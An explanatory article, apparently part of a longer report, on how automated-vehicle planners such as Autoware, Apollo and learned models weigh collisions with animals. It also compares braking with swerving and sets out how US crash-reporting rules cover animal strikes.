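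A developer can give deer a high weight without any concern for deer. Suppose the developer counts only vehicle damage and human injury, uses the Center for Large Landscape Conservation's average costs per collision, and puts the cost of a hard stop at $100, an invented figure. The collision probability that justifies a hard stop is then 0.7% for a deer ($14,000), 0.2% for an elk ($45,000) and 0.1% for a moose ($82,000). No probability would justify a hard stop for a cat that does no damage. In a comment under his 2010 post, Templeton similarly wrote that the goal was to prevent collisions that might harm people and vehicles, and that protecting animals was "worthwhile, but secondary".

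### When the label is uncertain

Suppose a classifier gives a small moving object a 10% probability of being a child and a 90% probability of being a dog, and the collision costs are still 1,000 for a child and 5 for a dog. The expected cost of hitting the object is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = 104.5, so the braking threshold is just under 1%. If the planner uses only the most likely label, dog, the threshold is 20%. At a 5% chance of collision, only the planner that uses both labels brakes hard.

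In this example, the dog is protected mostly because the object might be a child. Even if there were no penalty for hitting a dog, the threshold would still be 1%. A better classifier that assigns a 99.9% probability to the object being a dog removes this protection, because the expected penalty falls to about 6 and the threshold rises to 17%. Developers could therefore make a car less likely to brake for dogs by improving its perception, without changing any weight.

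The same reasoning applies to objects with no label. Suppose one unknown object in 1,000 is a person, one in 100 is an animal with a collision penalty of 20, and the rest are bags, leaves and sensor noise with no penalty. The average penalty is then 1.2, and the car brakes hard only if the chance of hitting the object exceeds 83%. A developer who set the penalty for "unknown" this way would treat unidentified animals much like litter, because most unidentified objects are litter.

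### Autoware's labels and margins

Autoware is open-source driving software that companies and universities use in test vehicles, shuttles and research. It handles obstacles mostly through separate modules, each with its own rules, that developers can add or remove. Its settings are mainly lists of object classes, distances and braking limits, which have a similar effect to explicit penalties for collisions.

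ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the list of labels that its programs exchange, has twelve entries. One is "animal", which covers every species. Another is "over-drivable", for objects that the car can safely drive over, with a leaf as the example. A frog could arguably qualify, since driving over one doesn't endanger the car. Each label comes with a probability, so a planner could in principle do the calculation for the child and the dog.

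Planning software can use an "animal" label only if a detector assigns it. Autoware has published a detector that combines lidar with optional cameras and has only five classes: car, truck, bus, bicycle and pedestrian. Autoware's *lidar transfusion* describes a second detector with the same classes. A car using either detector could still register a deer through a separate program, documented on ROS Index, that groups lidar points that are close together into objects without identifying them. The deer would then typically reach the planner as "unknown".

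How the planner treats unknown objects therefore matters a great deal for animals. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* gives default distances for driving around a stopped object. It predates the animal support that Autoware added to other planning modules in June 2026. The module draws a box around the object with a small buffer, then keeps at least a "hard margin" between the car and the box, plus a "soft margin" if there is room. The last column gives the buffer plus the hard margin.

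| Class | Buffer | Hard margin | Soft margin | Smallest planned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
| Bicycle | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
| Car, not parked | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m |
| Unknown | 0.1 m | −0.2 m | 0.7 m | −0.1 m |

The negative gap means that the module accepts a path overlapping the measured outline of an unknown object by 10 cm. It probably allows this because many unknown objects are overhanging branches or noise, and a car that had to clear them all would often get stuck. When there is enough room, the soft margin raises the gap to 0.6 m. On a narrow street, though, the module treats an unidentified dog lying at the roadside the same way as a branch, and another module would have to stop the car from clipping it.

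Before the car moves sideways, the module checks whether other road users make the new path unsafe. By default, this check covers cars, bicycles and pedestrians but not unknown objects. A car pulling out around a parked van could therefore start to move toward a dog classified as unknown in the next lane, unless another module intervened.

The documentation has no entry for animals, and the module never steers around objects whose class is not on its list. The module would apparently have protected a dog less if the software had correctly labeled it as an animal than if the software could not identify it. Adding a class to the label set can therefore leave animals less protected until every module that uses the label has a rule for it.

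### Rules for stopping

A separate module in Autoware stops the car for vulnerable road users. According to Autoware's *Road User Stop*, it responds by default to pedestrians and bicycles but not to motorcycles or unknown objects, and its settings have no entry for animals. It limits braking to 2.5 m/s², even for pedestrians. At that rate, the braking distance from 30 mph is 36 m, compared with 13 m for a hard stop.

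Another module stops the car for any obstacle type its users have switched on. Autoware enables this module by default. If stopping would take harder braking than a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because its developers did not design it for emergencies. Version 1.9.0, dated June 24, 2026, added support for animal and hazard labels, according to the change log in ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*. The same release reworked the shared code that selects which object types count as targets, as ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_planner_common* shows. Users can now have the car stop for animals if its detector labels them as animals, but the change log doesn't show whether this setting is on by default.

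Autoware has a separate module for objects moving into the car's path, described in *Run Out*. The module ignores any object whose label is not on a target list. For other objects, it predicts when the car and the object will each reach the point where their paths cross. Users can set it to ignore a collision if the car will reach that point first and cannot stop before it. This makes sense for a deer that would pass behind the car, since braking could put the car in the deer's path. But the setting relies on predicted arrival times, which are least reliable for an animal that may stop or turn.

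The module also waits to act until it has predicted a collision continuously for a set time. A longer wait prevents braking for noisy predictions, but the car then has to brake harder when the danger is real. A deer that keeps changing direction may repeatedly restart the wait.

The team that installs the software can change most of these settings. Autoware's *planning tuning* describes a vehicle on a university campus with many pedestrians, where the team switched off steering around them. It also says users can disable any class "according to your preference". Other modules can still stop the car for people when this steering is off. But two vehicles running the same version of Autoware may treat a dog differently because one setting differs.

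### Size limits in emergency braking

Emergency braking often works without classifying the obstacle, which should help protect animals that the classifier fails to identify. But it still has to filter out noise, and developers commonly do this by size. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, describes this kind of filter in its documentation, *autoware autonomous emergency braking*. The software groups lidar points into clusters and discards any cluster with no point above a minimum height. Users can also set the minimum number of points that counts as a cluster. Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator* describes an older component that removes detected objects with too few lidar points, on the assumption that they are false positives.

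A minimum height can exclude an animal that is taller than the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 cm and a cat stands 25 cm tall. The software keeps the cluster of laser points only if a beam hits the top 5 cm of the cat. With beams 0.1° apart, the rows of points are 3.5 cm apart at 20 m, so at least one row always hits that band. At 75 m the rows are 13 cm apart, and a row hits the band in only about four scans out of ten. If the cat lies down, its whole body is below the limit and the software discards it at any distance.

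*Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that reacted quickly but was oversensitive. Its frequent false alarms could disrupt normal driving and reduce users' confidence. The researchers limited monitoring to a corridor whose length depends on speed, and added an object-size threshold to help identify hazardous obstacles. The corridor reduces false alarms without singling out small animals, but the size threshold means the system gives no weight to any animal smaller than the threshold, although nobody may have considered animals when setting it.

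### Apollo, patents and harm-based planners

Baidu's Apollo, another widely used open-source system, has no animal label among its main object types in versions up to 9.0, released in 2023. The types are vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and three kinds of unknown object: movable, unmovable and unspecified. The best available label for a dog is therefore "unknown movable", which indicates to the planner that the object may move.

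In a 2018 paper, Baidu's engineers described how an earlier version of the Apollo planner scores obstacles. The penalty for passing an obstacle is zero beyond a set distance and rises as the path gets closer. Inside a minimum distance, the planner applies a large fixed collision penalty. The formula doesn't depend on the object's class, so on its own it would treat a dog and a child alike. Apollo's developers can still treat them differently by using class-specific rules elsewhere in the code.

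Patents show what companies have considered. In 2014 Google patented a method for deciding when a car should move to get a better view of the road. The method multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by a number for its severity, as in *p·C*. In the patent's worked example, hitting a pedestrian has the highest severity number. A company that extended the method to animals would have to choose a severity number for hitting a deer.

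Patents on automated driving also often list animals among the objects a system might detect, but this is weak evidence of what the cars actually do. A company can patent a method it never uses, and lawyers write such lists broadly to cover as many cases as possible. The numbers in a patent's worked example may only illustrate the method.

Some academic planners calculate the penalty for a collision from the expected harm instead of assigning a fixed number to each class. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published one in 2023. It multiplies the probability of each collision by the expected injury, which it estimates mainly from the masses and speeds involved. It then weighs the total risk against how unevenly a path spreads that risk among road users.

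This approach is useful for animals because it does not require a separate decision about each species. But these models estimate injuries to people. Hitting a deer barely slows a car, so a model based on the change in speed would predict little harm to the car's occupants. It would probably also underestimate the danger of hitting a moose, whose body strikes the windshield. To count the animal's injuries, developers would need a second model and a number, again a class weight, for converting those injuries into equivalent human ones.

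### Weights in learned planners

An end-to-end model may contain no explicit collision penalties, but it still brakes at some level of risk, and that level implies a weight. Rearranging the threshold formula gives *C* = *B*/*p*. If a model brakes hard for dogs only when the chance of hitting them reaches 20%, it behaves like a planner that penalizes hitting a dog five times as heavily as a hard stop.

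When a model learns by imitation, the weight it implicitly gives to hitting an animal comes partly from the drivers in the recordings, who may have braked for dogs but driven over squirrels. The choice of recordings also affects this weight, since a team that removes clips of hard braking because they look like bad driving would also remove many of the best examples of people avoiding animals.

How often animals appear in the training data has a separate effect on the planner. Training typically minimizes the average error over all clips. If one clip in 100,000 shows an animal in the car's path, these clips contribute about 0.001% of the average when errors are of similar size, so a model can ignore animals entirely with almost no increase in its average error. Showing the animal clips 100 times as often raises their share to about 0.1%. That factor of 100 influences how many animals the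 car hits, though an engineer might regard it as a technical setting.

In reinforcement learning, the weights are again explicit, at least to the developers. A model that receives a penalty *C* for hitting an object and *B* for braking hard does best on average by braking when *p* exceeds *B*/*C*, the same threshold as before. If the simulator contains no dogs, or if the penalty covers only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the model learns nothing about avoiding dogs at this stage. If the penalty were the same for every object, the car would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a child.

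Tesla's August 2026 notes don't give the size of the rewards or of the penalty for hard braking, so outsiders can't work out Tesla's threshold from them. The notes do mention extra training on small animals, which should still make the car avoid them more often if the rewards penalize hitting them.

Tests also affect the weights, because developers keep the versions of a model that score well. nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners from Motional, groups animals with debris and poles as "generic objects". Its standard score for a scenario falls to zero if the planner causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, but is only halved if the planner causes one collision with another kind of object, such as a dog or a traffic cone. In *nuScenes*, Motional's detection benchmark, missing an animal doesn't lower the score at all.

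A company's own tests could be much better than these, but they would need enough animal scenarios to reveal a change. Suppose the old version hit 10% of the dogs in its tests and the new one hits 12%. With 50 scenarios, that is a difference of one dog, which could easily be chance. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take several thousand scenarios. If the new version is also smoother and faster, the team will probably release it without knowing that it hits more dogs.

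A tester could estimate a model's implied weights by running the same scene with a child and with a dog of similar size, moving in the same way, and comparing when the car brakes. Later braking for the dog could be due to a lower weight, slower detection or a different prediction of its movement. In a modular system, the tester can rule out the last two causes by giving the planner the same box and predicted path each time and changing only the label. A pure end-to-end model has no label to change, so the tester has to alter the images, and an unconvincing artificial dog may itself delay detection.

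## Braking against swerving

When an animal appears too close for a comfortable stop, a car can brake hard in its lane or steer around it. Safety organizations almost always tell human drivers to brake. State Farm advises drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane, according to Auto Futures' *Cars ‘n’ Wildlife*, and Consumer Reports says "Brake, don't swerve". Russ Rader, a spokesman for IIHS, told the Daily Herald that in most cases the best thing is to hit the animal, because a driver who swerves may lose control and hit someone else, leave the road or roll over.

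Many drivers swerve anyway. *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife* describes a survey in which 78% of respondents said they braked to avoid animals and 49% said they swerved, so at least a quarter gave both answers. Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* reports that one in five Australian drivers would swerve.

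### Injuries and deaths from swerving

The clearest American comparison is more than twenty years old. CDC's *Nonfatal motor vehicle animal crash related injuries United States 2001 2002* estimated that emergency departments treated 26,647 vehicle occupants a year after encounters with animals on the road. Half were hurt when they hit the animal and half when they swerved to avoid it, according to the Associated Press' *Animals blamed for many highway injuries*. The data came from a national sample of hospitals, and the split depends on what patients said about the crash and what staff wrote down.

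Nobody counts the swerves that end safely, so an even split doesn't mean that the two responses are equally dangerous. Half of 26,647 is about 13,300 people, or one injured person for every 110 or so of the roughly 1.5 million deer collisions a year at the time. Swerving would be riskier than that only if Americans swerved for animals fewer than 1.5 million times a year, or about once per driver every 125 years. They almost certainly swerve far more often, which would make the average swerve less risky than the average collision. But many swerves are probably slight, slow or for animals that would have moved anyway, so this average is a poor guide to the risk of an emergency swerve at 65 mph. Ann Dellinger of the CDC told the Associated Press that the agency couldn't say whether braking or swerving was better.

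Counts of deaths often leave out those from swerving, as the IIHS count does. That may be why its average for 2020 to 2024 is 200 deaths a year and the AAA Foundation's is 277. If swerving explained the whole gap, it would account for 28% of the foundation's total, but the two counts may differ in other ways. The AAA Foundation planned a closer analysis of at least one state with detailed records, which could show directly what share of the deaths involved swerving.

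For its *Analysis of Deer Involvement in Missouri Traffic Crashes* (2003), the Missouri State Highway Patrol searched the federal file of fatal crashes for cases in which a driver's evasive maneuver contributed to the crash but no vehicle hit a deer. It found one such death in 2002, compared with three in crashes where a vehicle hit a deer. It could not do the same for injuries because the state's crash records did not identify drivers who had avoided a deer.

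*Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022*, by contrast, reports that every fatal crash followed a direct hit on an animal. Direct hits with no further events caused 78.8% of the injuries, and failed attempts to avoid an animal caused only a few percent. This is weak evidence that swerving is safe, because police may record a car that misses an elk and hits a tree as an ordinary run-off-road crash. Australian figures don't settle the question either. RACV, a motoring organization, cites 20 deaths in Victoria over five years in which "striking or avoiding" a wild animal was a factor, but doesn't separate the two.

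Drivers who stay in their lane and hit the animal may still leave the road afterward. *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed* (Williams and Wells, 2005) reviewed police reports on 147 fatal crashes. According to *Tiz the Season for Stupid Deer Tricks, $1.5 Billion Worth* (The Auto Channel, 2004), a reprint of the IIHS press release about the study, in 36% of the crashes a passenger vehicle or truck hit the animal, then ran off the road and hit a fixed object or overturned. Some of these drivers may have swerved before or after the impact, but the categories don't show how many. In another 10%, the impact threw the animal through the windshield of an oncoming vehicle, so hitting an animal can also endanger people in other vehicles. The study also found that 60% of the people killed in vehicles had not worn seat belts.

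Consumer Reports notes that about 20% of US crash deaths happen when a vehicle leaves the road and hits a solid object. That figure shows how dangerous trees and poles are, but it includes crashes from all causes. IIHS found that 42% of the drivers killed in such crashes in 2024 were over the usual legal limit for alcohol.

### The distance each maneuver needs

Suppose a deer is standing across the middle of the lane. A car 1.9 m wide has to move about 2 m sideways to clear it. In the simplest version of the maneuver, the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* for half the time, then at the same rate in the opposite direction, so that it ends up travelling straight ahead. If the whole move covers a distance *y* in a time *T*, each half covers *y*/2 in *T*/2. Therefore *y*/2 = *a*·(*T*/2)²/2, which gives

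*T* = 2√(*y*/*a*)

On dry asphalt, a car can swerve briskly with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which moves it 2 m sideways in 1.4 seconds. A half-second delay before the car responds brings the total to 1.9 seconds. The distance needed to steer clear rises in proportion to speed, while the braking distance rises with the square of speed.

If the car can't stop in time, braking still lowers the speed at which it hits the animal. After braking at a rate *a* over a distance *d* from an initial speed *v*, the car's speed is

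√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

In the table, the car brakes at 7 m/s², and braking and steering both start after a half-second delay. The last column is for a car that detects the deer just in time to steer around it but brakes instead.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to steer clear | Impact speed with braking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 26 m | None |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 34 m | None |
| 50 mph | 47 m | 43 m | 17 mph |
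| 65 mph | 75 m | 56 m | 37 mph |
| 75 mph | 97 m | 64 m | 48 mph |

At about 44 mph, a car needs the same distance to stop as to steer around the deer. Below that speed, a car with room to steer around the deer also has room to stop, so there is little reason to swerve. At 65 mph, there is a 19 m stretch in which steering could prevent the collision but braking could not.

Steering therefore appears most favorable at high speeds, where losing control is most dangerous. It also appears more favorable on slippery roads, even though the tires are much closer to sliding. If the available braking and sideways acceleration both fall by half, the braking distance doubles but the time for the sideways move rises by only 41%, so the speed above which steering needs less room falls from 44 mph to 31 mph.

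The calculation also assumes that the car straightens out in time. A startled driver may steer only to miss the deer. That takes just 1 second of sideways acceleration, but the car is then moving sideways at 4 m/s and travels another 2 m before that motion stops. It ends up 4 m to the side of where it started, which on a two-lane road puts it fully in the oncoming lane or off the pavement. Even the controlled 2 m move takes the car more than a meter over the line of a normal 3.6 m lane.

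A car that swerves without braking also keeps its speed. If it hits a tree, it hits at close to 65 mph, while a car that braked from 56 m away would hit the deer at 37 mph, with about a third of its original energy. A braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows. At 65 mph, detecting the deer at 40 m instead of 30 m lowers the impact speed by about 7 mph, and detecting it at 70 m instead of 60 m lowers it by about 14 mph.

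A car can brake and steer at once, but both use the same tire grip. If the tires can provide 7 m/s² in any direction, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² leaves √(7² − 4²), or about 5.7 m/s², for braking. Starting at 65 mph, a car that does both needs about 50 m to clear the deer, compared with 56 m for steering alone, and passes it at 47 mph. Few people could divide the grip this precisely in an emergency.

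### Moose, empty lanes, motorcycles and trucks

Whether swerving is worth the risk depends on what happens if the car hits the animal. Let *h* be the chance that someone is seriously hurt if the car brakes and hits it. Let *q* be the chance that the swerve goes wrong, and *L* the chance that someone is seriously hurt if it does. Considering only people, swerving is the safer choice when

*q·L* < *h*

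Suppose that a failed swerve seriously hurts someone 20% of the time, and that the chance of serious injury from hitting an animal after braking is 0.5% for a deer and 10% for a moose. With these invented numbers, the car should steer around the deer only if the swerve fails less than 2.5% of the time, and around the moose only if it fails less than 50% of the time.

A moose can stand 7.5 feet (2.3 m) at the shoulder, according to the CDC's *Injuries from Motor-Vehicle Collisions with Moose*, and its body often collapses the windshield. *Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade* cites a series of patients injured in moose crashes, 9% of whom died. That rate can't be applied to all moose collisions, because the series leaves out people who weren't injured. *Investigating factors influencing fatalities and injuries in animal-vehicle crashes* names camels as a similar danger.

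The Daily Herald printed a rule of thumb for human drivers based on these differences. Under this rule, a driver with no time to check the other lanes should drive through an animal shorter than the hood. The driver should avoid a taller animal if possible, though hitting it may still be better. A computer could estimate the animal's height from lidar or camera data without identifying the species. But a moose is longer than a deer, so the car may have to swerve about 2.6 m to clear one, which takes 1.6 seconds.

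An empty lane beside the car reduces *q*. On a highway with several lanes in each direction, the car mainly has to check that nobody is beside it or coming up fast from behind. On a two-lane road, it needs far more room. Moving out, passing the animal and moving back takes about 3.6 seconds, including the delay. If an oncoming car is also travelling at 65 mph, the gap between them shrinks by about 210 m in that time. A clear view that far is common on straight roads but rare on winding ones, and at night there could be an unlit cyclist in that stretch of road.

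Hitting an animal is much more dangerous for motorcyclists than for people in cars. In the Missouri State Highway Patrol data, 31 of 35 motorcycle collisions with deer injured or killed someone, compared with 170 of 2,256 for ordinary cars. Motorcycles were involved in 46.8% of fatal animal crashes in São Paulo state, according to *Pay or prevent?*, and motorcyclists made up 51.7% of the animal-related serious casualties in a North Queensland study, *Road crashes involving animals in Australia* (2008).

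Even so, riders get similar advice. WCMU (2025) reports that Michigan State Police tell them to use both brakes as hard as they can. If they can't stop, they should release the brakes before swerving in the direction opposite to the deer's, because a leaning motorcycle needs its tire grip for turning and a locked front wheel usually brings it down. This matters for an automated car mainly when a motorcycle is behind it or in the next lane, since hard braking or a swerve could endanger the rider.

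The case for staying in the lane is strongest for heavy trucks. A 36-tonne truck that hits a 70 kg deer loses about 0.2% of its speed. A loaded tractor-trailer can roll over at a sideways acceleration of around 3.5 m/s², so the 4 m/s² swerve in the table might tip it over. There is little crash data on trucks. Medium and heavy trucks were the striking vehicle in nine of the 147 fatal crashes, or 6%, according to The Auto Channel. In Missouri, 4% of deer collisions involving trucks other than pickups caused an injury, about half the rate for cars.

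### Advice for humans and decisions by computers

The usual advice is meant for drivers who react late, turn the wheel too far and have no time to check the next lane. An automated car has these problems to a lesser degree. In his 2010 post on 4brad, Brad Templeton argued that a computer would never panic and could probably plot a course around the deer with no risk of skidding. He wrote that it would calculate whether the oncoming lane would stay clear for long enough, and might speed up to use a gap. It would also have slowed down beforehand if the road was slick.

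Hardware supports part of this argument. Stability control, standard on modern cars, brakes individual wheels to correct a skid after it begins. Software that controls the steering and each wheel's brake can plan a swerve that stays within the tires' limits from the start. If such planning cuts the failure rate of swerves from, say, 10% to 1%, steering around a deer as well as a moose would be the better choice under the invented numbers above. A company that forbade its cars to swerve would then be accepting collisions they could safely avoid.

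*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) proposes that vehicles at SAE Levels 3 and 4 should be able to perform aggressive maneuvers inspired by professional and stunt drivers, accepting a higher risk of property damage in return for a lower risk of death. This reasoning supports such maneuvers to avoid a moose, but for most deer it favors braking, because hitting the deer mainly damages the car, while swerving could kill someone.

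The argument for keeping the human rule is that much of the danger of swerving remains even without a driver who might panic. The software has to estimate the road's grip before it uses it, and that estimate may be wrong if the car hits a patch of wet leaves halfway through the swerve. The animal may also move into the car's new path. In the 1.9 seconds the maneuver takes, a deer trotting at 4 m/s covers almost 8 m, or about two lanes. Font and Brown's simulated car avoided nearly all deer that kept a constant speed and direction, but did much worse when the deer turned. Braking helps wherever the deer goes, because a slower car gives it more time to leave the road and hits it less hard if it doesn't.

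False positives are also more dangerous when the car swerves than when it brakes. A car that mistakes a shadow for an animal may be hit from behind if it brakes, but it could hit an oncoming car head-on if it swerves.

Better detection doesn't clearly strengthen the case for swerving. Puppala and colleagues suggest their thermal system could one day support evasive maneuvers, which depend on early and accurate detection. But a car that detects a deer early enough can usually stop. Steering is most useful when detection comes late, which is also when the software has the least information about what the object is and where it is going.

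A reasonable compromise is to brake immediately in every case and steer out of the lane only if hitting the animal at the reduced speed would seriously endanger people and the sensors have confirmed that the space beside the car is free. A car following this rule could steer around a moose on an empty highway but would usually stay in its lane for a deer. It would not leave its lane for a dog unless the developers also counted harm to the dog.

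Such a car could still shift sideways within its lane. A 1.9 m wide car in a 3.6 m lane has about 0.85 m free on each side. At 4 m/s², a 0.8 m shift takes 0.9 seconds, or 1.4 seconds with the delay. That may be enough to miss a dog or cat near the edge of the lane without crossing a line. The advice to human drivers rarely mentions this option, probably because few people could do it accurately under stress.

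### Tests of evasive steering

Some researchers have proposed similar rules. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes a model that brakes first and steers only once braking can no longer prevent the collision. Most models use the time left before impact to determine when to steer. In one study the survey covers, the system steered around pedestrians in a human-like way at up to 30 km/h (19 mph). At those speeds, a car can normally stop in a shorter distance than it needs to steer clear. The survey found few evasive-steering models based on machine learning.

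*Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a road test of avoiding animals, although its obstacle was not an animal. It tested automated steering around a stationary obstacle that appears suddenly, a scenario known as the moose test. The tests used a small electric car weighing 925 kg on a university campus in Japan. The planner minimized an objective function with four terms: closeness to the obstacle, instability, departure from the desired speed, and steering effort.

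In a worked example in the paper, with equal weights on all four terms, the best response to an obstacle 1 m ahead was to steer at 53% of the maximum and not brake. When the researchers doubled the weight on safety and cut the weights on speed and steering, the best response became maximum steering with 35% of maximum braking. The choice between braking and swerving can therefore depend on the weights developers set, even when the car, speed and obstacle are the same.

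Computing time was the main difficulty. The planner looks for the best path by repeatedly improving an initial guess, but the car's computer had time for only ten rounds. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the previous plan is a poor initial guess, and the planner tended to steer too sharply. Gharavi and colleagues therefore added a simpler program that calculates how far the car could move sideways if it steered as hard as possible. A weighting function blends the two outputs and gives more weight to the simpler program when the planner has difficulty finding a good path.

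In the hardest test, the car was travelling at about 7 m/s (16 mph) and had 1.4 seconds before impact. The planner alone found no way to avoid the obstacle, but the combined system steered around it. Braking could also have worked, since the car had almost 10 m left and would have stopped in 7 m if it braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. The experiment therefore shows that a modest computer can plan a swerve in time, but not that swerving was the better response. It also provides little evidence about swerving at 65 mph, where a mistake is far more dangerous, or around a moving animal, since the obstacle stayed still and a moose may move.

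There appear to be no published tests of an automated car steering around a moving animal, or a realistic dummy of one, at highway speed. Auto Futures reports that Volvo's large-animal detection, which is on sale, warns the driver and then brakes. According to Volvo's documentation, the system does not work for animals that are running, partly hidden or seen from the front or back, or for small ones such as cats and dogs. Developers have good reason not to let a system swerve for a running moose if it has trouble detecting one.

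### The risk of being hit from behind

Braking hard in the lane is also risky, because the driver behind may not react in time. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second hits the first whenever the time gap between them is shorter than the second driver's reaction time.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 mph, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², the second hits the first at about 25 mph, just as the first comes to a stop. If the first car brakes at half that rate and the second still brakes at 7 m/s², the second can stop well short of it. But the first car then needs about 46 m to stop instead of 23 m. Detecting the animal earlier gives the car room to brake more gently, which protects the people behind as well as the animal.

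Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10695* (2025) reproduces Waymo's account of a May 2025 crash in Paradise Valley, Arizona, which the company filed under the Standing General Order, the federal rule that makes companies report certain crashes. On a clear morning, a Waymo car with its automated system engaged was leaving an intersection on a green light, in the leftmost lane, when a cat began to enter its lane. The car braked, but its front touched the cat, which ran away. The car stopped, and an SUV directly behind hit its right rear.

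A third vehicle stopped behind them, but a fourth then hit both it and the SUV. All four were damaged, at least one airbag deployed and a tow truck removed at least one vehicle. Waymo reported no injuries.

The report does not give the car's speed before it braked, how hard it braked or how closely the SUV was following, so it is impossible to tell whether gentler braking would have prevented the rear-end collision or killed the cat. Drivers are expected to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and a person in the Waymo car's place might well have braked for the cat. One crash also can't show how often such braking causes a collision, because the order does not require companies to report the times a car brakes for an animal and nothing else happens.

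Unlike most startled drivers, an automated car can monitor the vehicle behind it while braking. If the SUV was very close, the software could in principle have used a higher braking threshold for the cat, or eased off the brakes once the cat was clear. Swerving was not an obvious alternative. Swerving right would have taken the car in the direction the cat was running, since it came from the car's left, and swerving left would have taken the car toward the other side of the street.

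## Animals struck by automated vehicles

The Paradise Valley crash is public because companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Most of what outsiders know about such vehicles hitting animals comes from these reports. The rules are about people and property, so whether a company has to report an animal's death depends on whether the animal had an owner, how the crash damaged the car and how automated the car was.

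### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, does not mention animals in any of its definitions. It defines a crash as a physical impact with "another road user" or property that causes property damage, injury or death. Its examples of road users are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it defines a vulnerable road user as "any person" who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.

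Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, or an air bag opens. For systems at SAE Levels 3 to 5, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, but only for Level 3 to 5 systems and only if there was property damage. Damage above $1,000 always counts, and smaller damage counts if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it hit another vehicle or an object. NHTSA restated the main thresholds in a Federal Register notice in May 2026.

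American law treats dogs and cats as their owners' property, so injuring one counts as property damage. Since there is usually no second vehicle, the company must report it whatever the pet's market value. A wild raccoon has no owner, so hitting one causes reportable property damage only if the collision damages the car, for example by cracking the bumper. Even then, a strict reader could argue that this is not a crash at all, because a raccoon is neither property nor a road user. Waymo reports such cases anyway. Sensors cannot tell whether a cat without a collar has an owner, so it could belong in either category.

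The table applies the thresholds to six situations in which no person is hurt.

| What happens | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car injures a pet, no damage to the car | Monthly report | No report |
| Car kills a raccoon, no damage to the car | No report | No report |
| Car kills a raccoon, cracked bumper | Monthly report | No report |
| Car kills a deer and needs a tow | Report within five days | No report |
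| Car kills a deer and an air bag opens | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Car brakes for a cat and misses it, car behind does $500 of damage | No report | No report |

The last row matters for the debate about braking because the most likely harm from stopping hard for a cat is a minor rear-end collision, which the order does not cover unless the damage exceeds $1,000 or someone is hurt.

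A pet's death does not count as a fatality, because the order's explanation of that term refers to "the person killed". A company whose vehicle runs over a dog therefore reports it monthly, under the same rules as property damage such as a broken fence.

The Level 2 column leaves out far more collisions, because there are millions of Level 2 cars and only a few thousand driverless ones. The Tesla that struck the gray deer in 2024 was a Level 2 car, and at that time a tow was enough to require a report. Under the current rules, Tesla would not have to report a similar crash if nobody went to hospital and no air bag opened, even if the repair cost thousands of dollars. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A company that operates its own taxis can learn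 of most collisions from the cars' data.

The reports are also hard to count by species. The definitions in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), written for the previous version of the order, include a field for what the vehicle hit, with "Animal" as one of its values, but no field for the species. The species appears, if at all, in a written narrative, which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential business information. Tesla withheld its robotaxi narratives for months, but EVWire has since published the full text of 17, covering July 2025 to March 2026.

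Even the "Animal" code can be wrong. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8632* shows that Waymo first filed its report of a dog struck in San Francisco in August 2024 without the code, then corrected the entry later. A count of animal collisions based on the original file would have omitted this one.

Counts from different years are also hard to compare because the June 2025 amendment added the property-damage threshold for less severe crashes. A bump against a wild animal that caused little or no property damage may have appeared in the earlier data but not in the later data. A company's count could therefore fall without any change in how its cars respond to animals.

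### What Waymo's reports describe

Six Waymo reports filed under the current rules, all available on the site Platform Aeronaut, cover a range of animal collisions. Two involve wild animals: a deer in Burlingame, California (*Report 30270-15249*) and a raccoon in Del Valle, Texas (*Report 30270-13663*). The other four involve domestic animals, one in San Francisco (*Report 30270-13270*), one in Los Angeles (*Report 30270-15002*), and two in Austin (*Report 30270-11840* and *Report 30270-11698*). The fifth column below gives a car's stopping distance from the reported speed, assuming the usual half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

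| Date and place | Animal | Local time | Speed | Distance to stop | Narrative mentions slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Austin | Domestic animal | 2:45 a.m. | 16 mph | 7 m | No |
| September 2025, Austin | Apparently a cat | 11:34 p.m. | 26 mph | 15 m | No |
| November 2025, San Francisco | Domestic animal | 8:17 p.m. | 20 mph | 10 m | No |
| January 2026, Del Valle | Raccoon | 3:02 a.m. | 49 mph | 45 m | Yes |
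| May 2026, Burlingame | Deer | 1:03 a.m. | 48 mph | 44 m | No |
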